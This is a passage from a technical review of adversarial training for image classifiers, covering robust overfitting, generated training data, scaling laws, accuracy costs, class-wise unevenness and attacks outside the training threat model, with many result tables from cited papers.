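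The other figure is 76.4%, which Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, obtained by giving the same 73.71% network a new final layer. This layer compares an image's features with typical features for each class. It computes the typical features partly from the other images in the batch, so an image's label can depend on which images are processed with it. Wang acknowledges that the design masks gradients, and therefore attacked two stand-in networks and added Square Attack. Under the same protocol, the unmodified network scored 74.1%, slightly above its leaderboard score, so the protocol is not obviously harsher than AutoAttack. Until someone else has tried to break the new layer, about 75% is the safer figure.

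### Robust overfitting

Much of the progress since 2019 has come from more and better training data. Without it, adversarially trained networks can overfit. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training and measured robust accuracy on the test set throughout. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 epochs. Accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

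Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
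| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | L2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

Ordinary training rarely behaves like this. Large networks can fit their training images almost perfectly and still improve on new ones, so practitioners usually train for as long as they can. Robust overfitting also differs from the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training. Robustness declines more slowly and isn't lost entirely, and the problem affects multi-step training too.

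A developer who monitors only clean accuracy will miss robust overfitting. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) note in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that clean accuracy continues to improve on both training and test images while robust accuracy rises on the training images and falls on the test images. The network is still getting better at recognising objects, but the resistance to perturbations it learns is increasingly specific to the 50,000 training images and does not carry over to new ones.

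The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the best version of the weights. Early stopping brought plain PGD training to 56.8%, about the same as the 56.6% that had made TRADES look like a large advance. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, it fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They chose the best epoch using the test set, which slightly inflates the peak, but hardly enough to explain a drop of eight points.

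They also tried gentler learning-rate schedules, larger and smaller networks, penalties on large weights, and two forms of data augmentation (randomly altering the training images for variety). Some of these slowed the decline, but none clearly beat early stopping. The one exception was adding unlabelled images, which produced better networks at some epochs, although the results varied greatly from one epoch to the next.

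### More photographs, then generated ones

Robust overfitting disappeared when Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 photographs from a larger collection, with labels assigned by a classifier instead of by people. RobustBench lists two WideResNet-70-16 models that Gowal and colleagues trained in 2020. The model trained with extra data reached 65.87% robust accuracy, and the one trained without it reached 57.14%.

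Some of this gain is possible without new photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues combined a running average of the network's weights with CutMix, an augmentation that replaces part of one image with part of another. Averaging alone did not prevent overfitting, because worse later weights gradually replaced the good early ones in the average. With CutMix, the weights stayed good throughout training. Successive versions of the network had similar overall accuracy but made different mistakes, so averaging their weights worked somewhat like combining the votes of several networks. Using both methods raised the best result without external data from 57.14% to 60.07%.

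Training on generated images raised robust accuracy further. These images usually come from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing the noise in small steps. RobustBench does not count them as extra data. Their quality has mattered more than their number. WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10% with 100 million generated images in 2021 and 70.69% with 50 million from a better generator in 2023.

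Wu and colleagues measured the value of generated data most directly. They trained ViT-B/2, the smaller of their two transformers, for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs and 50 million generated images, and tested each network with 40 PGD steps:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
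| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The first 10% of generated images added almost six points of robustness and nearly twelve of clean accuracy. Training without any real photographs scored only 0.2 points below the best mixture. However, the full 17-point gap probably overstates what generated data adds to a well-run baseline. Wu and colleagues did not stop training early and always tested the final weights, so the network trained only on the 50,000 photographs probably had severe robust overfitting. The PGD figures are also not comparable with the AutoAttack record. The same architecture, trained for twice as long with 80% generated images, scored only 71.31% under AutoAttack.

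### Data, model size and training length

Record-setting papers usually change several things at once, but some pairs of results nearly isolate a single factor. The first three rows below use RobustBench's figures, and the rest use figures from Wu and colleagues.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra photographs added | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.14% → 65.87% |
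| Better generator, half as many images | WideResNet-70-16, 2,000 epochs | 66.10% → 70.69% |
| 36 million → 267 million parameters | WideResNet family, 100 million generated images | 63.38% → 66.10% |
| 85 million → 302 million parameters | Vision transformer, 2,000 epochs | 71.31% → 72.17% |
| 2,000 → 6,000 epochs | ViT-B/2 | 71.31% → 72.52% |
| 2,000 → 10,000 epochs | ViT-L/2 | 72.17% → 74.97% |

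Data had the largest effects. Training length came next in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Training the larger transformer for five times as many epochs added 2.8 points, while using a network 3.6 times the size added 0.9. The benefit of long training depends on the data. An epoch is 50,000 images, the size of the original training set, so 10,000 epochs use 500 million images, counting repeats. In the main runs, 80% of these were generated, so the network saw each generated image about eight times and each photograph about 2,000 times. Training on photographs alone causes robust overfitting after far fewer epochs.

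The record run otherwise followed a standard recipe. Wu and colleagues trained with TRADES and a ten-step attack, averaged the weights, and reused the 50 million generated images from the 2023 WideResNet work. The network scored 95.76% on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack (74.94% in the paper's full results table). Wu and colleagues also trained separate ViT-L/2 networks for two other benchmarks, for 6,000 epochs each. These reached robust accuracies of 86.06% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, where the best figure on RobustBench is 42.66%.

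The transformer itself accounts for only a small part of this gain in robustness. With the same images and 2,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 reached 71.31% robust accuracy against 70.69% for WideResNet-70-16, with a third of the parameters and a little over half the computation per image. Most of the rise to 74.97% came from training a larger model for longer. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, probably doesn't explain the gain by itself. Wu and colleagues replaced the usual one with a newer method called Lion, but using Lion to train a WideResNet-28-10 raised its robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%. The transformer did need Lion, since with the usual optimizer it reached only 75.06% accuracy on clean images.

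Wu and colleagues also varied β, the weight TRADES gives to resisting attacks:

| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |
| Clean accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |

On the ResNet-18 in the TRADES paper, raising β from 1 to 5 increased robustness by six points and reduced clean accuracy by five. Here, raising it beyond 3 lowered both. Wu and colleagues chose 3 for CIFAR-10, but it was robust on only nine more images out of 10,000 than β = 2, which had almost a point more clean accuracy. With this much data, raising β seems a poor way to gain robustness.

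### Scaling laws

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how much further more data, larger models and longer training could take adversarial training. They used scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from the resources used to train it. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. Each network saw almost every image only once, so the results reflect the value of new data rather than repetition.

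They also varied the quality of the images, using seven versions of their generators. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. The seven scores ran from 35.54 down to 1.65. One of their three formulas, with the exponents renamed, is

loss = E + A/Nᵖ + B/D^q

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third as the data grows. E is what remains when both are unlimited. Image quality changes E and B, so poor images make each new image less useful and also raise the floor that no amount of data can get below. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the formula on two generators that they had left out of the fit, and it predicted their losses well.

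The formula also shows how to divide a computing budget between network size (N) and data (D). With good images, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so a budget 100 times larger should go into a network about 9 times larger and about 11 times as much data. With the worst generator, the balance shifts heavily towards larger networks, because more bad images add little.

By this standard, the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more images. It scored 71.59%, a gain of 0.9 points. They then used more computation to train WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million images, counting repeats, with one photograph for every seven generated images. It reached 73.71%.

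The fitted curve flattens out near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching the human level, which Bartoldson and colleagues also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors of the time. That is up to a billion times as many operations as the 73.71% network took, which was over 10²¹.

The forecast is somewhat doubtful because it extends so far beyond the data, and the fit covers only one family of networks and one training method. A better architecture or training method can shift the curve. Wu and colleagues' transformer has already beaten the best WideResNet by 1.26 points, with the same number of epochs and slightly worse generated images. But even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, scaling up the current recipe won't reach 90% in practice.

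### What the remaining errors look like

Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether the ceiling predicted by their scaling law came from a flaw in the law or from the test itself. They showed three people the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network, and the people classified about 64% of them correctly on average. If they would also have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, the human score on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

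Some attacks change what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In some, no object was clearly visible. In 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network, because the altered picture now looked like, say, a different animal. This is probably a side effect of making networks more robust, since earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that adversarial images mislead people more easily when the attacked network is robust.

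The study used only three people, all members of the research team. The 90.46% figure also doesn't measure human robustness in the usual sense, because the attack targeted the network and not the people looking at the pictures. The invalid images still affect how to read the leaderboard, since leaving them out raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. The gap between network and people remains.

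A robust accuracy of 75% means that the network gets about one image in four wrong under attack. Wu and colleagues' network misclassifies about 4 in every 100 test images before any attack, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify another 21 by changing each colour value by at most 3% of its range, often too little for a person to notice. An attacker who can choose the picture has better odds, because white-box access lets them try many pictures in private and use only one that works.

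### ImageNet and larger training sets

On ImageNet, RobustBench uses half the budget, 4/255, but the images are larger and there are 1,000 classes instead of ten. *VanillaBench* reports an average robust accuracy of 46.69% for the 30 models listed and 62.12% for the best, a transformer with the MeanSparse add-on. Adapted attacks lowered MeanSparse's AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by two to three points, so its true ImageNet figure may be lower too.

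Larger networks and training sets also improve robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a one-billion-parameter network trained on one billion images. The network was trained against L-infinity perturbations, but its robustness to L2 perturbations was also about 14 points higher than the previous best for networks trained this way.

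A large training set does not necessarily make a network robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests fell into six categories: random perturbations, two kinds of geometric pattern laid over the image, inserted objects, common corruptions such as blur, and artistic renderings of the same objects. The study did not use AutoAttack or any other gradient attack, and it set no limit on the size of the change.

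The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that the attack makes the model misclassify. It fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training data. On the fitted line, a model with 1.2 million training images has a success rate of about 36%, and one with 22 billion still has about 23%. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a larger fall, of 13.4 points. Models with more data also tended to be larger, so the two effects are hard to separate.

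Careful data selection could make up for having much less data. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3%, and the SigLIP models that came closest had used about 155 times as much data. These results are limited evidence about worst-case perturbations, because none of the attacks searched for a model's weakest point. But when Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on images with geometric patterns, the networks coped with new arrangements of the pattern but not with new colours, an outcome familiar from adversarial training.

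## What does adversarial training cost?

An adversarially trained network usually misclassifies more unaltered images than an ordinary one and takes several times as much computation to train. It also protects some classes much better than others. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists these three, along with catastrophic overfitting, as the method's main practical problems.

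### Lost clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks normally report clean and robust accuracy, but rarely mention how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Niklas Bunzel supplied this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the robust models lacked, on average, against different ordinary models:

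| Benchmark | Robust models | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar architecture | Exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On ImageNet, the gap is 17.9 points against the best ordinary model but only 8.5 against ordinary networks of the same design. The larger figure matters to a developer choosing between a robust model and the most accurate one available, but only part of it comes from adversarial training. The best ordinary model is CoCa, which reaches 91.00% accuracy and was trained on a huge collection of captioned images. Bunzel tried to exclude models trained on extra data, but CoCa still leads the list, so the filter evidently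 misses some.

Comparing identical architectures comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but only 90 of the 186 models have an exact match, and just ten of those are on CIFAR-100. For most of the others, Bunzel used a similar network as a stand-in, and at least one of the CIFAR-100 comparisons looks wrong. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has 75.13% clean accuracy, supposedly 20.21 points below its stand-in. That would put the stand-in at 95.34%, which is its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. The 14.0-point figure is therefore more reliable than the 17.5-point figure.

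Even the exact matches may understate how much accuracy adversarial training loses. Many of the scores for ordinary networks come from the papers that introduced the architectures, and for ImageNet Bunzel chose an older training recipe over an improved one. Many of the robust networks were trained with newer recipes, and some with millions of additional images. An ordinary network trained with the same recipes and images would probably score higher than the baseline.

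The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models has shrunk. Robust CIFAR-10 models published in 2020 averaged 84.56% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 91.42%, while the best ordinary model stayed at 99.50%. On ImageNet, the robust average rose from 60.25% to 77.35%. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65%, and the more recent record-holding transformer reaches 95.76%. Still, a network with 93.65% accuracy misclassifies almost 13 times as many clean images as one with 99.50%.

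### Must accuracy and robustness conflict?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both robust and accurate. Every input has a label of +1 or −1. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time, and each of the others is only faintly related to it. For example, there could be 10,000 faint features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging them reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time.

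If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, the faint signal changes from 0.03 to −0.03, and the averaging classifier is right less than 1% of the time. A shift of 0.06 can't flip the first feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Combining the two kinds of feature does not help much. In 5% of unaltered inputs, the first feature contradicts the faint ones, and a classifier has to follow the faint ones to get these inputs right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it follows the faint features at least 80% of the time when the two disagree. Under attack, they disagree in 95% of inputs and the faint features are wrong, so the classifier gets at most 95% × 20% = 19% right. (In the remaining 5%, every feature points to the wrong label, and getting those inputs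 right would lower clean accuracy further.) At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is 76%. More data would not raise these limits, because the conflict between the features is part of the problem itself.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, offered an explanation that leaves more room for progress. In their main example, each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. Suppose there are 10,000 features. One centre has a value of +1 or −1 for each feature, the other has the opposite signs, and every feature has noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use one labelled example as its weights. Its margin on new inputs averages 10,000, which is enough for over 99.9% clean accuracy.

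But most of each weight is noise, and the attacker can exploit all of it. The absolute values of the weights add up to about 40,700, so an attack with ε = 0.25 takes about 10,200 off the margin and fools the classifier on roughly half of all inputs. Averaging four examples halves the noise, so the attack removes only about 5,400 and robust accuracy rises above 99%. Schmidt and colleagues proved more generally that, for a fixed ε, one example remains enough for clean accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, and no learning algorithm can do much better.

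Their experiments fit this account. As they trained on more images of house numbers (SVHN), clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy. They found that nearly black-and-white data, such as MNIST, is an exception because a brightness threshold removes most of the need for extra examples. Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network learned such thresholds by itself.

The most direct reply to Tsipras and colleagues came from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured how close images of different classes come to each other in L-infinity distance, leaving aside a few duplicates and very noisy images:

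| Dataset | Smallest distance between a test and a training image | Smallest distance between two training images | Budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

If images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image makes no errors, even under attack. An attacked image is at most ε from its original, so it is more than ε from every image of another class. On CIFAR-10, the attack budget ε is about a seventh of the smallest distance in the table. In Tsipras and colleagues' construction, however, the classes overlap, and the attacker can move each faint feature by the full distance between the two class averages.

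This argument is weaker than it looks. L-infinity distance counts only the largest difference among 3,072 values, and two unrelated photographs almost always differ a lot somewhere. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that attacks within the CIFAR-10 budget made some pictures look like another class to the people they tested, so the classes are closer together than distances between existing photographs suggest. A robust classifier may also exist without being learnable. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and an algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate one, but warns that this does not mean an algorithm can learn a robust one.

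Yang and colleagues provide better evidence. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of its training images without an attack and about 93% under PGD. On test images, the figures were 83.51% and 43.51%. The network could be both accurate and robust on images it had seen, but it was less so on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved both scores in several cases. For a network trained with TRADES on SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and accuracy under PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%.

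The shrinking gap in recent models supports Schmidt and Yang more than Tsipras. Training on generated images has raised both clean and robust accuracy, which would be hard to explain if the two were already in direct conflict. Most of the loss in older models therefore probably came from too little data and poor generalization. Some conflict may remain at higher accuracy, and with fixed data a developer can still trade a little of one for the other, for example by changing β in TRADES.

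### Recovering accuracy by mixing two classifiers

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, recover some clean accuracy without any new training. They run a robust and an ordinary classifier on the same image and mix their class probabilities:

(1 − α) · p_ordinary + α · p_robust

where α is at least one half. The method relies on a difference in confidence. Robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even if the correct answers are on attacked images and the mistakes are on clean ones. An ordinary network, however, is often extremely confident when an attack has fooled it. Bai and colleagues therefore ignore its confidence and give its chosen class a probability of 1. The robust network gets its way whenever its first choice leads its second by at least (1 − α)/α.

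On CIFAR-100, α is 0.986, so the required lead is about 0.014. Suppose the robust network gives "fox" a probability of 0.300 and "wolf" 0.295, and the ordinary network chooses "wolf". The mixture then gives "wolf" 0.305 and "fox" 0.296, so its output is "wolf". If the robust network had given "fox" 0.50 and "wolf" 0.20, the mixture would have given "fox" 0.493 and "wolf" 0.211, and its output would have been "fox".

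Before mixing, a formula with three adjustable numbers pushes the robust network's low scores towards zero and amplifies its high ones, which makes its confidence a better guide to whether it is right. Bai and colleagues choose the numbers by trying 512 combinations. The results under AutoAttack, adapted to this defence, were:

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Billion operations per image |
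|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust alone | 93.27% | 71.07% | 121 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixed | 95.19% | 69.71% | 151 |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust alone | 75.22% | 42.67% | 78 |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixed | 83.08% | 41.80% | 108 |
| ImageNet | Robust alone | 78.92% | 59.56% | 68 |
| ImageNet | Mixed | 81.48% | 58.50% | 137 |

The trade-off is best on CIFAR-100, with 7.86 points of clean accuracy gained for 0.87 points of robustness lost. The obvious weakness is that an attacker only needs to bring the robust network's top two classes close to a tie. The ordinary network then determines the prediction, and its robust accuracy is zero.

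Bai and colleagues tested for this. The ordinary network's all-or-nothing vote has no useful gradient, so they computed gradients on a smooth version of the mixture. With the score formula left intact, gradient attacks reduced CIFAR-100 accuracy only to 42.97%, and Square Attack found 12 vulnerable images they had missed. Bypassing most of the formula lowered accuracy to 41.80%, and Square Attack found no more vulnerable images.

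Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, try to keep more clean accuracy by letting the training attack change only the less important pixels. People can mark the important pixels by hand, or a program can pick those that most affect a trained network's output. The network can then learn from fine detail that a full attack would have spoiled. The authors report better clean accuracy and equal or better robustness, with the largest improvement at small attack budgets. The robustness result is somewhat surprising, because a real attacker can change the important pixels too.

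### Computing cost

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass, which computes the network's output and loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each PGD step adds one more of each. Training with K attack steps therefore takes K + 1 of each per update, so seven-step training takes eight and one-step training takes two.

The actual compute can be slightly lower. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so an ordinary update takes three units, where one unit is a forward pass. Roughly half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights, which the attack does not need. If the software skips that half, a PGD step takes two units and ten steps take 20. The final update adds three, bringing the total to 23 units, or 7.7 times an ordinary update. TRADES also trains on the clean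 image, which raises the total to 26 units, or 8.7 times. This is close to the factor of nine that Bartoldson and colleagues give for the usual ten-step recipe.

Larger networks and datasets multiply this computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that their CIFAR-10 training takes 7,822 × parameters × training images arithmetic operations. By this formula, training the 2023 record holder, with 267 million parameters and 100 million images (counting repeats), took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Training their own 73.71% network took over 10²¹, or about four weeks on one top-end processor at full speed, which real training does not sustain. The whole study, with hundreds of training runs, took over 10²².

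Developers can reduce the computation somewhat. According to the same scaling laws, a network half the ideal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation, and it then needs less computation each time someone uses it. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* reports a method that needs 63% less computation than a strong version of TRADES, with similar robustness and 1.6 to 1.9 points more clean accuracy. But Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than ordinary training. They also had trouble reproducing some leading methods exactly, so a developer may need several computationally intensive attempts to match a published score.

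### Uneven protection across classes

Average robust accuracy can hide very weak classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class, and measured errors separately for each:

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under PGD, adversarial training |
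|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |

Adversarial training made every class more robust, since PGD fooled the ordinary network on all images. But the resulting network correctly classified about two thirds of attacked cars and only about one sixth of attacked cats. Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by 23.5 points for cats and 4.3 for cars. Xu and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign recogniser that performs well overall but is easy to fool on a few signs, which an attacker would naturally choose.

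They explain the pattern with two classes of unequal spread. In one dimension, let the easy class centre on −2 with a standard deviation of 1 and the hard class on +2 with a standard deviation of 2. The boundary with the fewest clean errors is at −0.34 and misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. An attacker with ε = 1 can push every point one unit towards the other class, so the best robust boundary is at 0.24, where errors would be fewest if the centres were −1 and +1. On clean data, this boundary lowers the easy class's error to 1.3% and raises the hard class's to 18.9%.

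The example explains why the gap between classes widens, but it also predicts that accuracy on clean images should rise for easy classes, and in Xu and colleagues' experiment it fell for cars and ships. Similarity between classes probably matters too. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found uneven accuracy between classes across many datasets, architectures and training schedules, and attributed it partly to some classes sharing features with others, which makes them easy to confuse.

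Most remedies make training concentrate on the weak classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes methods that give difficult classes more weight in the loss and others that focus on whichever class is currently worst. Some later methods listed in *GF-Score* (2026) instead adjust the strength of the training attack for each class. However, in the experiments in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, adjusting the class weights to narrow the differences between classes lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

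## Which attacks still defeat adversarially trained networks?

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against attacks similar to those it met in training. An attacker can still succeed by making a different kind of change to the input, searching harder for a change within the same size limit, or training a new attack against the finished system. Of the three, searching harder has reduced the accuracy of leading image classifiers the least.

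### Other kinds of perturbation

Most of the networks discussed so far were trained against L-infinity attacks, which can change every colour value by a small amount. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees or shifting its colours can change many values by far more than 8/255 while the picture looks much the same. Training against changes of up to 8/255 gives no guarantee against these larger ones.

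Other distance limits also allow different attacks. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and the usual L1 limit on CIFAR-10 is 12. An L-infinity attacker who moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a much larger total change, about 96, but an L1 attacker can concentrate the change in a few values, for example by moving 12 of them across their whole range.

Scionis and colleagues attacked 20 CIFAR-10 networks under each limit, using 1,000 test images. Their largest set of attacks gave these robust accuracies for six of the networks:

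| Trained against | L1, budget 12 | L2, budget 0.5 | L-infinity, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (ResNet-18) | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| L2 (ResNet-18) | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| L-infinity (first in their L-infinity ranking) | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| L1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity together | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |
| Changes to a few pixels | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

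The two ResNet-18s are the fairest comparison because they come from the same paper. Training against L2 instead of L-infinity attacks lowered L-infinity robustness by 13 points but raised accuracy under L1 attacks from 4.4% to 43.6%.

The linear classifiers compared earlier show how L-infinity training can make a network more vulnerable to concentrated changes. One classifier has 784 weights of 0.05 and a margin of 2. An attacker must change at least 40 pixels to fool it, because changing one pixel by its full range moves the score by only 0.05. L-infinity training favours the other classifier, which puts a weight of 4 on a single input. Changing that input from 0.5 to −0.5 moves the margin from 2 to −2.

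Some ImageNet networks are much better than others at resisting kinds of attack they weren't trained against. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, one network trained only against L-infinity attacks had 29.7% accuracy under L-infinity attacks but 1.9% under L1 attacks with a budget of 40. Another network, also trained only against L-infinity attacks, had 51.3% and 40.7%.

### A few strongly changed pixels

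Sparse attacks change only a few pixels but can give them any colour. Gradients are a poor guide for such attacks because they describe the effect of small changes, and a completely new colour is a large one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack that uses gradients only to propose changes. It starts by giving random colours to a random set of pixels. At each step, it uses the gradient to propose which of these pixels to restore, which others to change instead, and what colours to use. It then runs the network on the new image and keeps the swap only if it brings the network closer to a mistake. Without this check, the share of CIFAR-10 images that survived the attack was 11 to 29 percentage points higher.

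A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so 20 pixels make up about 2% of it. The attack left these accuracies:

| Network | Pixels changed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5 | 6.0% |
| Ordinary training | 10 | 0.1% |
| L-infinity training (five networks) | 20 | 3.1–8.5% |
| L2 training (four networks) | 20 | 6.4–11.8% |
| PGD-style training against sparse attacks | 20 | 34.8% |
| TRADES-style training against sparse attacks | 20 | 58.0% |

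L-infinity training helped a little, since changing 20 pixels did about as much damage to the networks trained this way as changing five did to the ordinary one. On ImageNet, even this small benefit is doubtful. After the attack changed 20 of an image's 50,176 pixels, an ordinary ResNet-50 had 17.2% accuracy, and two L-infinity-trained ResNet-50s had 20.3% and 16.9%.

Training on sparse attacks works better, but the protection is narrow. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, two networks trained this way had 0.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks. Some of their apparent resistance to sparse attacks also came from misleading gradients. The stronger of two purely gradient-based attacks left the TRADES-style network with 80.5% accuracy, while a random search that ignored gradients reduced it to 61.4% and the new attack reduced it to 58.0%.

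Adversarial training against sparse attacks is slow because the training attack usually needs about 20 steps. When Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried a single step in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, robust accuracy for the PGD-style method fell from 36.2% to 0.0%. This is catastrophic overfitting again, but here the one-step attack picks the wrong pixels, whereas in L-infinity training it makes changes of the wrong size. The usual remedies therefore do little. Zhong and colleagues got better results by smoothing the loss, mainly with soft labels, which spread some of the target probability over several classes. Their one-step method reached 63.0% robust accuracy in 50 minutes, compared with 65.5% in over five hours for the best 20-step version.

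### Training against several kinds of attack

Training against several kinds of attack at once cannot always make a network robust to all of them, because robustness to one kind can rule out robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for both spatial and distance-limited changes.

The problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed, described earlier, shows why. An L-infinity attacker can reverse its 10,000 faint features but cannot flip the first, much stronger one. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the first feature from +1 to −1, but using the same budget on the faint features would move their average by only 0.0002. A classifier that relies on the first feature therefore resists the L-infinity attacker but always fails against the L1 attacker, and the reverse is true of one that relies on the faint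 features.

In practice, gradient masking made the results worse than this trade-off required. Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST networks, trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together, reached only about 50% accuracy because L-infinity training teaches MNIST networks to threshold pixel brightness. A threshold's output stays flat until a pixel crosses it, so an L1 or L2 attacker cannot use the gradient to find which pixels to change. A network trained only against L-infinity attacks scored higher under L2 PGD than one trained against L2 attacks, but gradient-free attacks still found its weaknesses.

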